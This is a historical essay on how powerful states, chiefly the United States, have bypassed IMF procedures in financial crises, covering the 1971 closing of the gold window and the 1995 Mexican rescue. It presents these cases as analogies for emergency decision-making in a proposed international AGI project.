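# How great powers bypass multilateral institutions in financial crises, and what it implies for emergency decisions in an international AGI project

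## The formal route for emergency lending and the ways around it

The International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund) lends to governments that have run short of foreign money. Delegates drafted its founding treaty at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The treaty took effect in December 1945, and the Fund now has 191 member countries. In a typical case, investors are selling a country's currency, its central bank is using up its dollars to slow the fall, and its importers and debtors will soon be unable to pay foreigners. The members agreed in advance who decides on a rescue, by what vote and on what terms.

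In several of the worst crises since 1971, a powerful state, most often the United States, did not wait for that procedure. It lent its own money, changed the rules by announcement, or agreed the terms with a few other finance ministries before the Fund's directors voted. Each of these is a bypass, meaning a crisis decision that a powerful state takes outside, alongside or over the formal procedure of the responsible multilateral body. The earliest episode is President Nixon's decision in August 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold, and the latest is the US Treasury's currency support for Argentina, which began in October 2025.

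Some people have proposed that several states should jointly build or control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The same problem would probably arise in such a consortium. It would have a board and voting rules, it would face emergencies, and its strongest member would probably be able to act alone, as the IMF's strongest member, the United States, has been for eighty years.

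### From request to first payment

Under the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), the current text of its founding treaty, the Fund lends only when a member asks, and it deals only with that member's treasury, central bank or similar agency. After a request, the Fund sends a staff team to the country's government. According to the factsheet *IMF Lending*, the two sides have to agree on how much money the country lacks and which policies would close the gap. Those policy commitments are the loan's conditionality. They might include a floor under the central bank's reserves, a ceiling on government borrowing, or a change in the law.

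The borrowing government sets out its commitments in a Letter of Intent to the Executive Board, which must approve every IMF loan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the Board has 25 directors. The biggest members each have their own director, and most of the others share one with other countries, so a single director may represent a dozen countries or more. Staff write up the programme for the Board, and directors send the papers to finance ministries and central banks at home, which reply with instructions. Small members have little influence over the Board's decision, but they see the deal before the IMF lends any money.

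The Board then votes. Approval releases only the first instalment, and the others follow as the country carries out the programme. A borrower that misses a target gets nothing further unless the Board waives the condition. The record of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2008), sets out this sequence in November 2008, two years before Ireland went through it.

No clause sets how long this process takes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Board simplified its procedures, and the IMF reports that emergency money was in many cases available within weeks of a request. A full programme takes longer because it must first be negotiated, and a government that is losing reserves every day may not have time for that.

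### Quotas, votes and the veto that does not cover loans

Every member has a quota, its financial share in the Fund. The quota determines how much the member pays in, nearly all of its votes, and how much it can normally borrow.

The treaty divides 5.502 per cent of all votes equally among the 191 members, which gives each less than 0.03 per cent. Each member also gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota. The SDR is the Fund's own unit, and its value follows a basket of five major currencies. At the April 2025 exchange rate, 100,000 SDRs were worth about $136,000. The United States has the largest quota and 16.49 per cent of the votes.

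The IMF sets borrowing limits as multiples of a member's quota. In December 2024 the Board kept the normal limits at 200 per cent of quota in any one year and 600 per cent in total, according to *Lending*, a chapter of the IMF's 2025 annual report. A member with a quota of $1 billion can therefore borrow $2 billion in a year and owe up to $6 billion. The earlier limits were 145 and 435 per cent, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported when the Fund raised them. Loans above the current limits are called "exceptional access", and the Board attaches tougher requirements to them.

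The treaty also contains an older and much lower ceiling, under which the Fund's holdings of a borrower's currency should not exceed 200 per cent of its quota. Since members generally pay three quarters of their quota in their own currency, a country reaches that ceiling after borrowing about 125 per cent. The Fund may waive the ceiling, and has to for any loan that uses the full normal limit. So a majority has always been able to lift the Fund's limits on loan size. The treaty also shifts some voting weight towards creditors when members vote on such a waiver. A member gains one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its currency that the Fund has lent out, and a borrower loses votes at the same rate, up to a quarter of its quota-based votes.

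The United States has a veto over only some IMF decisions. Decisions that need 85 per cent of total voting power include changes in quotas, sales of the Fund's gold, new allocations of SDRs and amendments to the Fund's treaty (IMF 2016). All the other members together hold 83.51 per cent, so none of these can pass without US support.

Approving a loan is not on the list, so it falls under the treaty's default rule, a majority of the votes cast. The United States is the largest shareholder, but under that rule, if every member voted, it would need allies with about another 33.5 per cent of the votes to approve or defeat a loan.

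The US veto still affects lending indirectly, because the Fund lends mainly what its members have put in. In 2023 the members approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas, the figure in Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The increase would leave the American voting share unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, but it cannot take effect until the US Congress consents. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to get that consent, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. Anyone at the Fund who wants the money therefore has a reason to keep the US Treasury content, however the votes on a particular loan would fall.

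### The Exchange Stabilization Fund

The United States can also lend without going through the IMF. The Treasury Secretary can lend from the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) with the President's approval and without a new vote of Congress.

The ESF is older than the IMF. *From Obscurity to Notoriety* (Schwartz 1996) traces the ESF's money to the government's decision to raise the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, which added $2.8 billion to the paper value of the gold it already owned. The Gold Reserve Act of January 1934 created the ESF, and $2 billion of that gain financed it. Its official task was to steady the dollar's exchange rate. American officials suspected Britain of using its own secret fund, the Exchange Equalisation Account, to push the pound down, and they wanted a similar secret fund. Only $200 million went into the working balance. Most of the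 rest sat idle until 1947, when the United States used it to pay part of its subscription to the new IMF.

The Act made the Secretary's decisions final and "not subject to review by any other officer of the United States". The ESF keeps what it earns, so the Treasury does not need an annual appropriation, and Congress loses that yearly chance to ask questions. Two later rules require more information but do not give Congress a vote. Under a 1977 amendment, the President must tell Congress in writing that "unique or emergency circumstances" require any loan to a foreign government that runs for more than six months in a twelve-month period. Since 1978, the Treasury has also had to send the banking committees a monthly statement.

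It is debatable whether the ESF was ever meant to lend to foreign governments, and Schwartz thought it was not. The statute referred to stabilising the dollar, but the Treasury had little to do in the currency markets before 1961 and turned to lending dollars to poorer countries. Ten Latin American governments had such agreements between 1936 and 1961, Mexico most often. Schwartz also thought the fund's design breached the separation of powers, though she acknowledged that no court had tested this.

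Schwartz was not a neutral historian of the ESF, since she considered currency intervention pointless and doubted that the loans had stabilised any borrower. Her objection about the mandate also looks weaker after 1977, when Congress set conditions for foreign loans of more than six months and so accepted that the ESF makes foreign loans. Congress quarrelled with the Treasury over the power in 1995, when the ESF lent to Mexico, but left it in place. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025) treats the current statute, section 5302 of title 31 of the US Code, as a broad grant of authority to the Treasury Secretary.

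The ESF's assets grew from $320 million in 1960 to $42.6 billion in June 1995. Profits account for part of the growth, but $11.9 billion of the 1995 total consisted of SDRs. The IMF had allocated most of these to the United States as a member, and the Treasury keeps them in the ESF. The Federal Reserve credits the ESF with dollars against them. The IMF thus helped to finance a fund that the United States, its largest member, can use to lend without it. Schwartz deducted the liabilities that come with the SDRs and put the ESF's net worth in 1995 at no more than $26.9 billion.

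In September 2025 the US Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) had about $35 billion in liquid assets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The IMF's general lending account has resources of $1.3 trillion. The ESF is fast but small, and a single $20 billion swap line, the size Argentina received in October 2025, commits more than half of its liquid assets.

The Treasury could once stretch the Exchange Stabilization Fund through what officials called warehousing, in which the Federal Reserve gave the fund dollars in exchange for foreign currency. In March 1990, members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee doubted that this was legal, since it gave the Treasury money that Congress had not appropriated, but the committee raised the limit from $10 billion to $15 billion at the same meeting. In January 1995 it raised the limit again, to $20 billion, for the Mexican rescue,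 though the Treasury had not used it by the time Schwartz wrote.

### A swap line, with numbers

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can lend much more than the ESF because it creates the dollars it lends. It does this through swap lines, in which it provides dollars to a foreign central bank in exchange for that bank's currency and reverses the trade later at the same exchange rate. According to the Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps*, a page from April 2009, the legal basis is section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, and the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, authorises each line. No treaty governs which central banks the FOMC chooses. Fourteen had dollar lines in April 2009, including the Bank of Korea.

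In an example with invented figures, the Bank of Korea draws $1 billion for 84 days at an exchange rate of 1,400 won to the dollar.

1. The Bank of Korea sells the Federal Reserve 1.4 trillion won. The Federal Reserve credits $1 billion to the Bank of Korea's account in New York and leaves the won in an account of its own at the Bank of Korea.
2. At the same time the two sign a second, binding trade: on day 84 the Bank of Korea will buy its won back at 1,400 to the dollar.
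3. The Bank of Korea lends the dollars to Korean commercial banks that have dollar debts to pay.
4. On day 84 the commercial banks repay. The Bank of Korea returns the $1 billion, recovers its 1.4 trillion won and pays interest, which at 3 per cent a year comes to $7 million.

If the won falls to 1,600 to the dollar before the second trade, 1.4 trillion won will be worth only $875 million. The Federal Reserve would lose $125 million if it had simply bought won. Because the rate for the second trade is fixed in advance, the Federal Reserve gets its full $1 billion back. The Bank of Korea does not lose either, provided that the commercial banks repay it in dollars.

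Suppose instead that one of the commercial banks fails, owing $100 million. The Federal Reserve is not a party to that loan, so the Bank of Korea still owes it the full $1 billion. The Bank of Korea must now spend 160 billion won to buy the missing dollars, up from 140 billion on the first day. The foreign central bank therefore bears all the credit risk on the commercial banks, and a default exposes it to the exchange rate as well. The Federal Reserve bears the risk that the Bank of Korea itself will not pay, which would leave it holding won that had lost value, in an account at the institution that had just defaulted. It will therefore be selective about which central banks it lends to.

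All of this depends on what the borrower does with the dollars. If a central bank sells them to support its own currency, nobody will owe it dollars on day 84. It must then obtain the whole sum at the exchange rate on that day, and the lender's chance of repayment depends on whether the defence of the currency worked. The Treasury's swap with Argentina, funded from the ESF, was meant to support the peso, so it is considerably riskier than the Federal Reserve's 2008 lines, although both are called swaps.

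An IMF loan is built the same way. The borrower "purchases" other members' currencies with its own and must normally buy its own currency back between three and five years later. The treaty requires it to make good any fall in that currency's value in the meantime. Schwartz, following the legal historian Joseph Gold, traced this form to an agreement that the ESF made with Mexico in November 1941. Both American instruments do roughly what the IMF does, but without the Letter of Intent, the papers to the capitals or the vote.

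### Three forms of bypass

A powerful state can get around the formal route in three ways:

- Acting outside the institution: it takes the decision itself, and the Fund hears of it along with everyone else.
- Lending alongside the institution: the Fund lends too, but the state adds its own money on its own terms.
- Steering the institution informally: the Board votes as usual, on a package that the leading states have already settled.

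Rescues often combine these methods. Lending alongside the IMF has been routine for the longest, since the Treasury usually combined its ESF loans with IMF programmes after the war. The ESF's share was small, and Schwartz noted that the arrangement helped the Treasury because the other lenders' money often gave the borrower the means to repay the ESF.

The IMF's Articles of Agreement also restrict some of these forms more than others. Members remain free to lend to one another, so a Treasury loan or a swap line breaks no IMF rule. Steering comes closer to breaking one, because the Articles oblige each member to "refrain from all attempts to influence any of the staff" in their work. But they do not bar a finance minister from telephoning other finance ministers, which is how most steering happens. The political scientist Randall Stone calls these unwritten procedures informal governance.

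Steering is also the hardest form to prove, because a vote looks the same on paper whether the directors weighed a proposal or merely ratified it. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* describes recent examples of Washington's influence. In 2025 the Fund gave its second-highest post to Bessent's former chief of staff. It has since folded its climate and gender units into a broader department, and it reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised President Trump's tariffs. The economist who got the job had also criticised them, but in a way that Washington found less confrontational. None of these decisions required an 85 per cent vote. But influence over appointments is only weak evidence of control over rescues.

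To compare rescues with each other, and with the formal route, one has to put the same six questions to each:

1. Who decided? The answer should be an office or a handful of people, since "the United States" can mean the President, the Treasury Secretary or the FOMC, and they answer to different bodies.
2. How fast? The pandemic loans, at some weeks from the request, are a rough benchmark for what the Fund can do in a hurry.
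3. With whose money? This settles who loses if the borrower does not repay.
4. On what criteria? A multiple of quota is a rule that a borrower can look up beforehand. "Unique or emergency circumstances" leaves nearly everything to the lender.
5. Who was excluded? It may be the Fund's other shareholders, the lender's own legislature, or countries in the same trouble that got no offer.
6. What followed? The Fund might approve the deal afterwards, rewrite its own rules to fit it, or find that the next borrower goes straight to Washington.

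## The United States ends the gold convertibility of the dollar, August 1971

On the evening of Sunday 15 August 1971, President Richard Nixon announced on television that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. No country had asked the IMF for a loan, so the Executive Board had no programme to vote on. The Fund's system of exchange rates depended on the United States' promise to exchange dollars for gold, which it withdrew unilaterally over one weekend.

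### The promise and the gold behind it

Under the rules agreed at Bretton Woods, every IMF member declared a fixed value for its currency, called a par value, which in practice was set in dollars. The dollar was fixed at $35 an ounce of gold, and the US Treasury sold gold at that price to foreign governments and central banks that wanted to cash in their dollars, an arrangement officials called the gold window. According to *From the History Books* (Ghosh, 2021), a short account on the IMF's blog, a member could change its par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". That meant, roughly, a payments gap that would not close at the existing exchange rate.

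Fixed exchange rates steadily added to the claims on American gold. When traders sold dollars for German marks, West Germany's central bank had to buy the dollars to stop the mark from rising. It could then ask the Treasury to exchange them for gold at $35 an ounce.

By the summer of 1971 the Treasury did not have enough gold to meet all these claims. The US delegation presented the figures that September to a working party of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed tariffs, and they appear in the *Report of the Working Party on United States Temporary Import Surcharge* (1971). Total American reserves had fallen from $26.2 billion in 1949 to $12.2 billion, including a little over $10 billion in gold. Foreign governments and central banks held more than $38 billion in claims on the United States. At the official price, those claims equaled nearly 1.1 billion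 ounces of gold, and the Treasury had roughly 300 million.

Liquid claims on the United States, including those of private holders, had risen from $21 billion in 1960 to more than $60 billion in 1971. The delegation's figures imply that reserves were about $19 billion in 1960 and covered nine tenths of the claims. By 1971 reserves covered a fifth.

### The weekend at Camp David

On 8 May, during an earlier run on the dollar, the Treasury produced a paper entitled "Contingency", according to the State Department's *Volume Summary*, a guide to the official American record. The paper proposed using the crisis to win a lasting improvement in the US balance of payments, through measures such as suspending gold sales, restricting imports and cutting the number of US troops in Europe and Japan. On 2 August the Treasury Secretary, John Connally, went through the main elements of a programme with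 Nixon.

On Thursday 12 August Nixon telephoned his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Haldeman's diary entry (Nixon Library, *August 12, 1971*) records that they had decided to go ahead with "the whole move" and would spend the weekend working it out at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland.

The first meeting there ran from 3:15 to 7 p.m. on Friday. Haldeman (1971), in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, lists Nixon, Connally, Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns, budget director George Shultz, Paul McCracken of the Council of Economic Advisers, and Paul Volcker, the Treasury official in charge of monetary affairs. He also lists White House aides Peter Peterson and John Ehrlichman and speechwriter William Safire. Herbert Stein, another of the economic advisers, is not on the list but also spoke.

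Burns argued for keeping the gold window open. He wanted Nixon to announce a freeze on wages and prices, spending cuts and a tax on imports, and to send Volcker abroad to negotiate new exchange rates. If a run on the dollar followed, Nixon could close the window the next day. Burns expected that closing it at once would lead other countries to retaliate and Americans to blame Nixon. Connally answered that foreign central banks would "nibble us to death", and asked why Americans should keep worrying about other countries. The diary leaves it unclear whether Connally or Nixon said that the country was broke and that anyone could topple it.

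They split differently over the import tax. Burns wanted it with a time limit, while Volcker wanted to keep it in reserve as a threat. McCracken pointed out that it would counteract closing the gold window, since cutting imports tends to hold the dollar up and the closing was meant to bring it down. Connally admitted that this might happen but wanted both anyway.

Nixon wavered over whether to close the gold window. On Friday evening he told Haldeman that he leaned towards Burns, who opposed closing it. At 4:30 the next morning he rang Haldeman to say that closing it might be right after all, according to Haldeman's diary entry in the Nixon Library's *August 14, 1971*. By late Saturday afternoon he had decided to close it, but he still had to win over Burns. On Sunday Burns told White House staff that he fully supported the programme.

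In the broadcast, Nixon said he had told Connally to "suspend temporarily" the exchange of dollars for gold and other reserves, except where the United States judged such exchanges to be in its own interest and that of monetary stability. Truman (2017), in *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System*, counts 42 words in the passage. Nixon also announced a 90-day freeze on wages and prices, several tax cuts, and a 10 per cent surcharge on dutiable imports, which he promised to lift once "unfair exchange rates" had ended.

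### Who heard, and when

Nixon opened the Friday meeting by forbidding any calls out of Camp David except to collect information. He planned at that point to speak at 9 p.m. on Monday and wanted nobody briefed before 7 p.m. that day. After moving the speech to Sunday, he also decided not to brief any members of Congress in advance, according to the entry in the Nixon Library's *August 15, 1971*.

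Nobody from the State Department or the National Security Council was at Camp David. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, later complained that nobody had consulted him or the Secretary of State, William Rogers, about a major foreign policy decision. On Saturday Nixon told Haldeman to ring Rogers, but only to say that strong action was coming and to ask whether he could accept a 10 per cent cut in foreign aid.

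Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, a Frenchman, was Managing Director of the IMF. TIME's *Money*, a profile from a few years earlier, described the Fund under him as an arbiter of exchange rates. Haldeman's diary entries from Friday to Sunday cover who should call television executives, newspaper editors, bankers, union leaders, governors and the chairmen of congressional committees, but don't mention Schweitzer or the IMF. If Nixon's aides applied his rule to the Sunday broadcast, Schweitzer could have expected at most two hours' warning. The log of Nixon's taped phone calls from 9:30 to 11:30 that night lists cabinet members, political allies, and his daughter and son-in-law, but no foreign official.

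The US mission in Geneva informed the GATT of the surcharge in a written notice dated 16 August, the day the surcharge took effect. GATT's *United States Temporary Import Surcharge* (1971) reproduces the notice. Also on 16 August, Volcker flew to Europe to explain the programme to European and Japanese officials, and most foreign exchange markets stayed closed for the rest of the week.

Connally had asked on Friday what notice the Germans had given before they let the mark float in May. The question was fair, because Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands had all abandoned fixed rates in the previous fifteen months. But these were imperfect precedents, because other countries set their par values in dollars, not in marks or guilders.

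### What the rules required

Truman describes the gold promise as a commitment that held the system together in practice. The IMF's Articles were stricter about exchange rates. Members had to keep dealings in their currencies within 1 per cent of par, and they needed the Fund's approval for changes in par that added up to more than 10 per cent. For some changes the Fund had to answer within 72 hours, a little longer than the 54 hours between the start of the Camp David meeting and Nixon's broadcast. The United States did not use this emergency procedure. After it closed the gold window, the dollar floated, and the Articles of the time made no provision for a currency without a par value.

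The surcharge raised a separate problem under the GATT. Article II barred each country from raising duties above the maximum rates it had agreed to. Article XII allowed a country with balance-of-payments difficulties to restrict the quantity of its imports. The Americans argued that since they were entitled to impose quotas, they could instead choose a surcharge, which did less harm to trade. The other members of the working party rejected this argument and concluded that the surcharge was incompatible with the agreement wherever it pushed duties above the agreed maximum. All but one of them also called it inappropriate.

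Other countries had also broken trade rules with import surcharges before the United States did. Truman cites a count of nine advanced countries that imposed them between 1955 and 1971. The other GATT members had tolerated these surcharges, sometimes granting a formal waiver, according to a study published by the Senate Finance Committee. Earlier governments had mostly used a surcharge to avoid devaluing, while the United States used one to make other countries raise the value of their currencies.

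The best legal support for the American case came from the IMF. The GATT had to accept the Fund's findings on a member's reserves and balance of payments. Three weeks after the broadcast, the Fund's representative told the working party that the surcharge was "within the bounds of what is necessary" to stop a serious deterioration. He added that new exchange rates would be a better remedy and that the surcharge was justified only until they were in place. When asked, he had no alternative measure to suggest. The Americans had bypassed the Fund, but they then quoted its representative's argument in their defence.

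Developing countries had the least say, though they had strong grounds for complaint. The United States ran a trade surplus with them as a group, so they could hardly have caused its deficit, yet the import surcharge covered about $3 billion of their exports. They asked for an exemption under a GATT article under which richer members were not supposed to raise barriers against them. The American delegate refused, arguing that exemptions would weaken the surcharge's effect and divert trade.

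The programme also avoided a vote in Congress. Only Congress could change the official gold price, and Nixon's party controlled neither house. Nixon imposed the surcharge by proclamation and declared a national emergency at the same time. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, the wording of the declaration seemed to prepare for using the Trading with the Enemy Act, which gave the President control over trade in an emergency. Nixon had told his advisers on Saturday that he preferred to avoid the Act but would use it if necessary.

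### Four months of bargaining and seven years of repair

The working party urged the United States to remove the surcharge within a short time but could not enforce this. In November a British minister told Parliament that the Americans would lift it only as part of a general monetary settlement (Hansard, 1971). Japan had the most reason to want a settlement, because the surcharge covered 93.8 per cent of its exports to the United States, worth 2.8 per cent of its national product, compared with 1.2 per cent for the European Community.

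The Group of Ten, which had eleven rich countries as members, negotiated the settlement. Its ministers met in London in September and in Rome at the end of November without reaching a final agreement. Nixon and the French President, Georges Pompidou, then agreed the outline in the Azores on 13 and 14 December. The United States would drop the surcharge and raise the official gold price from $35 to $38 an ounce, and currencies could move 2.25 per cent either side of their new rates. The Group of Ten's ministers agreed those rates at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 17 and 18 December. Most of the IMF's more than one hundred members had no minister at the meeting.

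The higher gold price cut the gold value of the $38 billion in foreign official claims by about 8 per cent, or some $3 billion. The loss was notional because the gold window stayed shut, but it fell on the governments that had kept their dollars when they could have asked for gold.

Nixon called the Smithsonian Agreement the most significant monetary agreement in the history of the world, but Britain gave up its new rate for the pound on 23 June 1972. By early August the free-market price of gold had reached $70 an ounce, and a White House aide warned Kissinger that Europeans might conclude they were defending the new rates alone, according to notes in the State Department's *International Monetary Policy, 1969–1972*. The United States devalued the dollar again on 12 February 1973. European governments closed their exchange markets on 1 March, and the currencies floated when the markets reopened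 two weeks later, according to the Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods*.

The law took longer to change. An IMF committee of twenty, which included developing countries, worked on a new system of fixed but adjustable rates. Truman judges that its effort failed, though some limited changes lasted. The main currencies floated in breach of the IMF's Articles for five years, until the second amendment took effect in 1978 and let each member choose its own exchange arrangement, including floating.

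Schweitzer had criticised the American measures in public. A White House tape log at the Miller Center lists his term of office and his criticism of the President among the subjects of a later conversation. The log records only topics, so it does not show whether Nixon wanted him gone.

### Whether the promise could have been kept

*International Monetary Fund and World Bank*, an essay by American Foreign Relations, calls Nixon's decision "to a large degree inevitable" because the system had no mechanism for correcting lasting imbalances. Other countries needed more dollars as their trade grew, and they got them mainly because the United States paid out more abroad than it took in. Each year of deficits added to the claims on a gold stock that was not growing. The economist Robert Triffin had warned of this instability since 1958, as Harry Johnson noted in *The International Monetary Crisis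 of 1971* (September 1971). American officials had partly acknowledged the problem before Nixon took office. In January 1969 a transition report told him that the dollar was already inconvertible in practice, since the Treasury could exchange dollars for gold only as long as few governments asked.

Truman, a former Federal Reserve and Treasury official, accepts that short-term capital flows had doomed the system, but he argues that nothing forced the United States to close the gold window on 15 August. In his account, the closure protected an economic stimulus programme that was meant to help Nixon win re-election in 1972 but was likely to weaken the trade balance and drain more gold. The diary supports him on timing, since it records Nixon saying on Saturday that he was only doing in August what he would have done in January anyway.

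In June 1969 an interagency group under Volcker presented Nixon with three options: devaluing alone, suspending gold sales at once, or negotiating changes with other governments. It recommended negotiation and warned that an early suspension would look coercive, but added that deadlock in the talks might one day justify suspension. Joanne Gowa describes this in *The President, Policy Implementation, and the Short Road to Camp David*, a chapter of her book *Closing the Gold Window*. She doubts that Nixon had a real choice, because she thinks the group included the first two options mainly for show.

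Given the arithmetic, the window probably could not have stayed open for long, with or without Burns's plan. There was also a sound reason to close it in secret, since any central bank that heard on Friday would have had a strong incentive to ask for its gold before Monday. But that reason does not apply to Schweitzer, who had no dollars to cash in, or to the surcharge, which Volcker would have held back.

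Nor does it explain why the United States did not go to the Fund for a new par value. The devaluation it accepted in December was about 8 per cent, small enough that the Fund would have had at most 72 hours to respond. The obstacles were that Nixon would have needed a vote in Congress, and that Volcker's group expected other countries to cancel out a devaluation by matching it. Connally wanted those countries under pressure to raise the value of their own currencies, and the Fund had no procedure for that.

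## Mexico, 1995

At the end of 1994, Mexico was running out of dollars. The IMF had a procedure for this, but Mexico's government went to the US Treasury first. After a larger plan failed in Congress, the Treasury turned to its Exchange Stabilization Fund. The rescue that came together in the early hours of 31 January 1995 combined $20 billion from that fund with $17.8 billion from the IMF. The IMF's directors learned the size of the IMF's contribution about two hours before the public did.

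### Debt that grew when the peso fell

Mexico's central bank kept the peso within a band against the dollar. Investors became wary of pesos during 1994, particularly after the leading presidential candidate, Luis Donaldo Colosio, was assassinated in March. The government did not want to devalue, cut spending or raise interest rates much further in an election year. It replaced much of its ordinary peso debt with tesobonos, short-term bills repaid in pesos but tied in value to the dollar. The government owed 3,460 pesos on a $1,000 tesobono at the exchange rate of 19 December 1994, and 6,350 pesos at the rate of 30 January 1995.

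Outstanding tesobonos rose from $3.1 billion at the end of March 1994 to $29.2 billion in December, and all of them came due in 1995, according to *Mexico's Financial Crisis* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Mexico's reserves had fallen to about $10 billion even before the devaluation.

The US government knew more about Mexico's problems than the IMF did. In October and November 1994, American officials warned their Mexican counterparts several times that the peso looked overvalued, though they could not say by how much. *Tequila Hangover*, the chapter on the crisis in James Boughton's history of the IMF, reports that the IMF's staff had no current figures for Mexico's reserves and relied on published ones, the latest from mid-October. On 30 November the IMF's Executive Board discussed a proposal for quick loans to well-run countries in temporary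 trouble. Even directors who opposed the idea praised Mexico's economic management.

### From the devaluation to the request for a loan

On Monday 19 December Zapatista rebels seized several towns in the southern state of Chiapas, and Mexican share and bond prices fell. The finance minister, Jaime Serra, met business and labour leaders that evening, because a standing pact obliged the government to consult them before changing the exchange-rate system. Serra proposed letting the peso float, but they refused, and the two sides agreed instead to devalue it by 15 per cent the next morning.

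Mexican officials kept the US Treasury informed as the plan developed, but nobody told the IMF. Stanley Fischer, the Fund's second-in-command, found out at about 11 p.m., when a Treasury official mentioned it during a phone call about the Middle East.

The new limit on the peso held for two days. Mexico lost more than $4 billion of reserves on 21 December alone, and on 22 December it let the currency float. By then the peso had fallen 28 per cent since that Monday.

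Mexico wanted to draw on its existing swap lines with the American and Canadian central banks. Drawing on them normally required a statement from the IMF that Mexico's policies were sound. Fischer telephoned the Managing Director, Michel Camdessus, who was on holiday in France. Camdessus refused to let the Fund vouch for Mexico unless the Mexicans at least asked for a visit by IMF staff, and after some resistance they agreed. The United States could legally lend without the Fund, but no government was willing to lend without the Fund's written assurance about Mexico's policies.

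On 26 December Serra and the central bank governor, Miguel Mancera, spent the day at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. They reached the IMF at half past nine that night and asked only for its endorsement. Mexico had joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the club of rich economies, in May, and borrowing from the Fund would have been a humiliation. Lawrence Summers, the Treasury's under secretary for international affairs, also thought Mexico had a temporary shortage of cash that the United States could handle with existing swap lines. Fischer persuaded the Mexicans to accept a staff mission, but they insisted on keeping it secret and refused to negotiate a programme.

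Mexico's president, Ernesto Zedillo, replaced Serra on 29 December, four weeks after taking office. The new minister, Guillermo Ortiz, had once sat on the IMF's Board and was more open to borrowing from it. On 6 January he was flying home from a meeting with creditors in New York when he heard that the peso was falling again, and he ordered the pilot to take him to Washington. He had lunch with Camdessus, and they announced that Mexico was asking the Fund for money. By then, seventeen days after the devaluation, the peso had lost 40 per cent of its value.

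### The guarantee plan fails in Congress

Ortiz's staff calculated that between $40 billion and $50 billion of external debt would come due soon, and the central bank had almost no reserves left after its own debts. Fischer and Summers met that weekend and settled on a $25 billion package, hoping it would persuade private creditors to renew the rest of the debt. They expected about $2.5 billion from the IMF, equal to Mexico's quota.

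On 12 January the US administration announced a much larger plan, under which Mexico would borrow up to $40 billion from private lenders and the United States would guarantee repayment of the principal. Mexico would pay fees high enough to cover the expected cost of the guarantees and to give it a reason to leave the scheme early. The guarantees needed congressional approval, and the leaders of both parties endorsed them. But on 25 January members of the House Banking Committee accused the Treasury Secretary, Robert Rubin, of using taxpayers' money to bail out Wall Street investors, and support in the House quickly collapsed.

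Camdessus had been working on a bigger IMF loan in the meantime. On 11 January he flew to Mexico City and back on a Mexican presidential jet, keeping the trip secret even from his headquarters staff. He promised Zedillo an "extraordinary effort" to find money. The next day he told the Board about the visit and asked for exceptional access. He warned that investors might pull out of other countries, that the failure of a model reformer would discredit open markets, and that world growth could suffer.

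Most of the European directors doubted that the crisis would spread far. Stefan Schoenberg, the German director, also objected to lending to one country in order to protect another. He argued that if Argentina was in danger, the Fund should lend to Argentina. Several directors were still opposed on 26 January, when Camdessus approved a draft loan of $7.8 billion, or 300 per cent of quota, and set the Board meeting for 1 February.

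On Saturday 28 January Ortiz told Rubin that Mexico could not make the next week's payments without help. President Clinton and his officials considered lending from the Exchange Stabilization Fund instead, an option Robert Bennett, a Republican senator, had suggested earlier in the month. On Sunday Summers met in Paris with the G7 deputies, finance ministry officials from the seven large advanced economies. He told them vaguely that the administration was looking at alternatives, and they thought he had promised to consult them before it chose one.

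On Monday evening the Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, called the White House to say he was withdrawing the guarantee bill because it would certainly lose. Around midnight Clinton agreed to lend Mexico $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The loan was half the size of the guarantee plan, and his advisers thought it was all the Treasury could safely spare.

### The morning of 31 January

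At one o'clock on Tuesday morning Summers rang Fischer with the news. Fischer asked him to delay the announcement until they could enlarge the package, since traders would attack the peso as soon as they saw that official support had shrunk. Summers said he could do nothing more. The New York markets would open at 9:30, and Rubin was due before a congressional committee at 10. At about the same time Edwin Truman of the Federal Reserve rang the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Swiss-based institution through which central banks co-operate, and asked it to raise a planned credit to Mexico from $5 billion to $10 billion.

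Fischer later said he had feared that "Western civilization as we knew it was coming to an end". Even so, he waited until just before six to wake Camdessus. Within an hour Camdessus had decided to ask the Board for $17.8 billion, more than twice the amount in the papers directors already had. At seven he told Rubin, who asked whether he could deliver such a loan. Camdessus answered that the Board would have to approve the loan if it wanted to keep him as Managing Director.

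The extra $10 billion came with a complication that staff called "10 minus X". Camdessus would ask central banks outside the Group of Ten to lend Mexico up to $10 billion, and the Fund would lend only the remainder. If they lent $4 billion, the Fund would lend $6 billion.

Camdessus called the directors together at nine, an hour earlier than usual and on a day when they did not normally meet. Schoenberg and the British director, Huw Evans, reacted bitterly because Camdessus appeared to have committed the Fund after consulting no one on the Board but the Americans. Camdessus asked whether anyone thought he had a real choice, and said he had promised only to bring the request to them. No one objected further to a public announcement, although the Board had not yet formally voted. At 11:15 Clinton and the IMF announced the package simultaneously.

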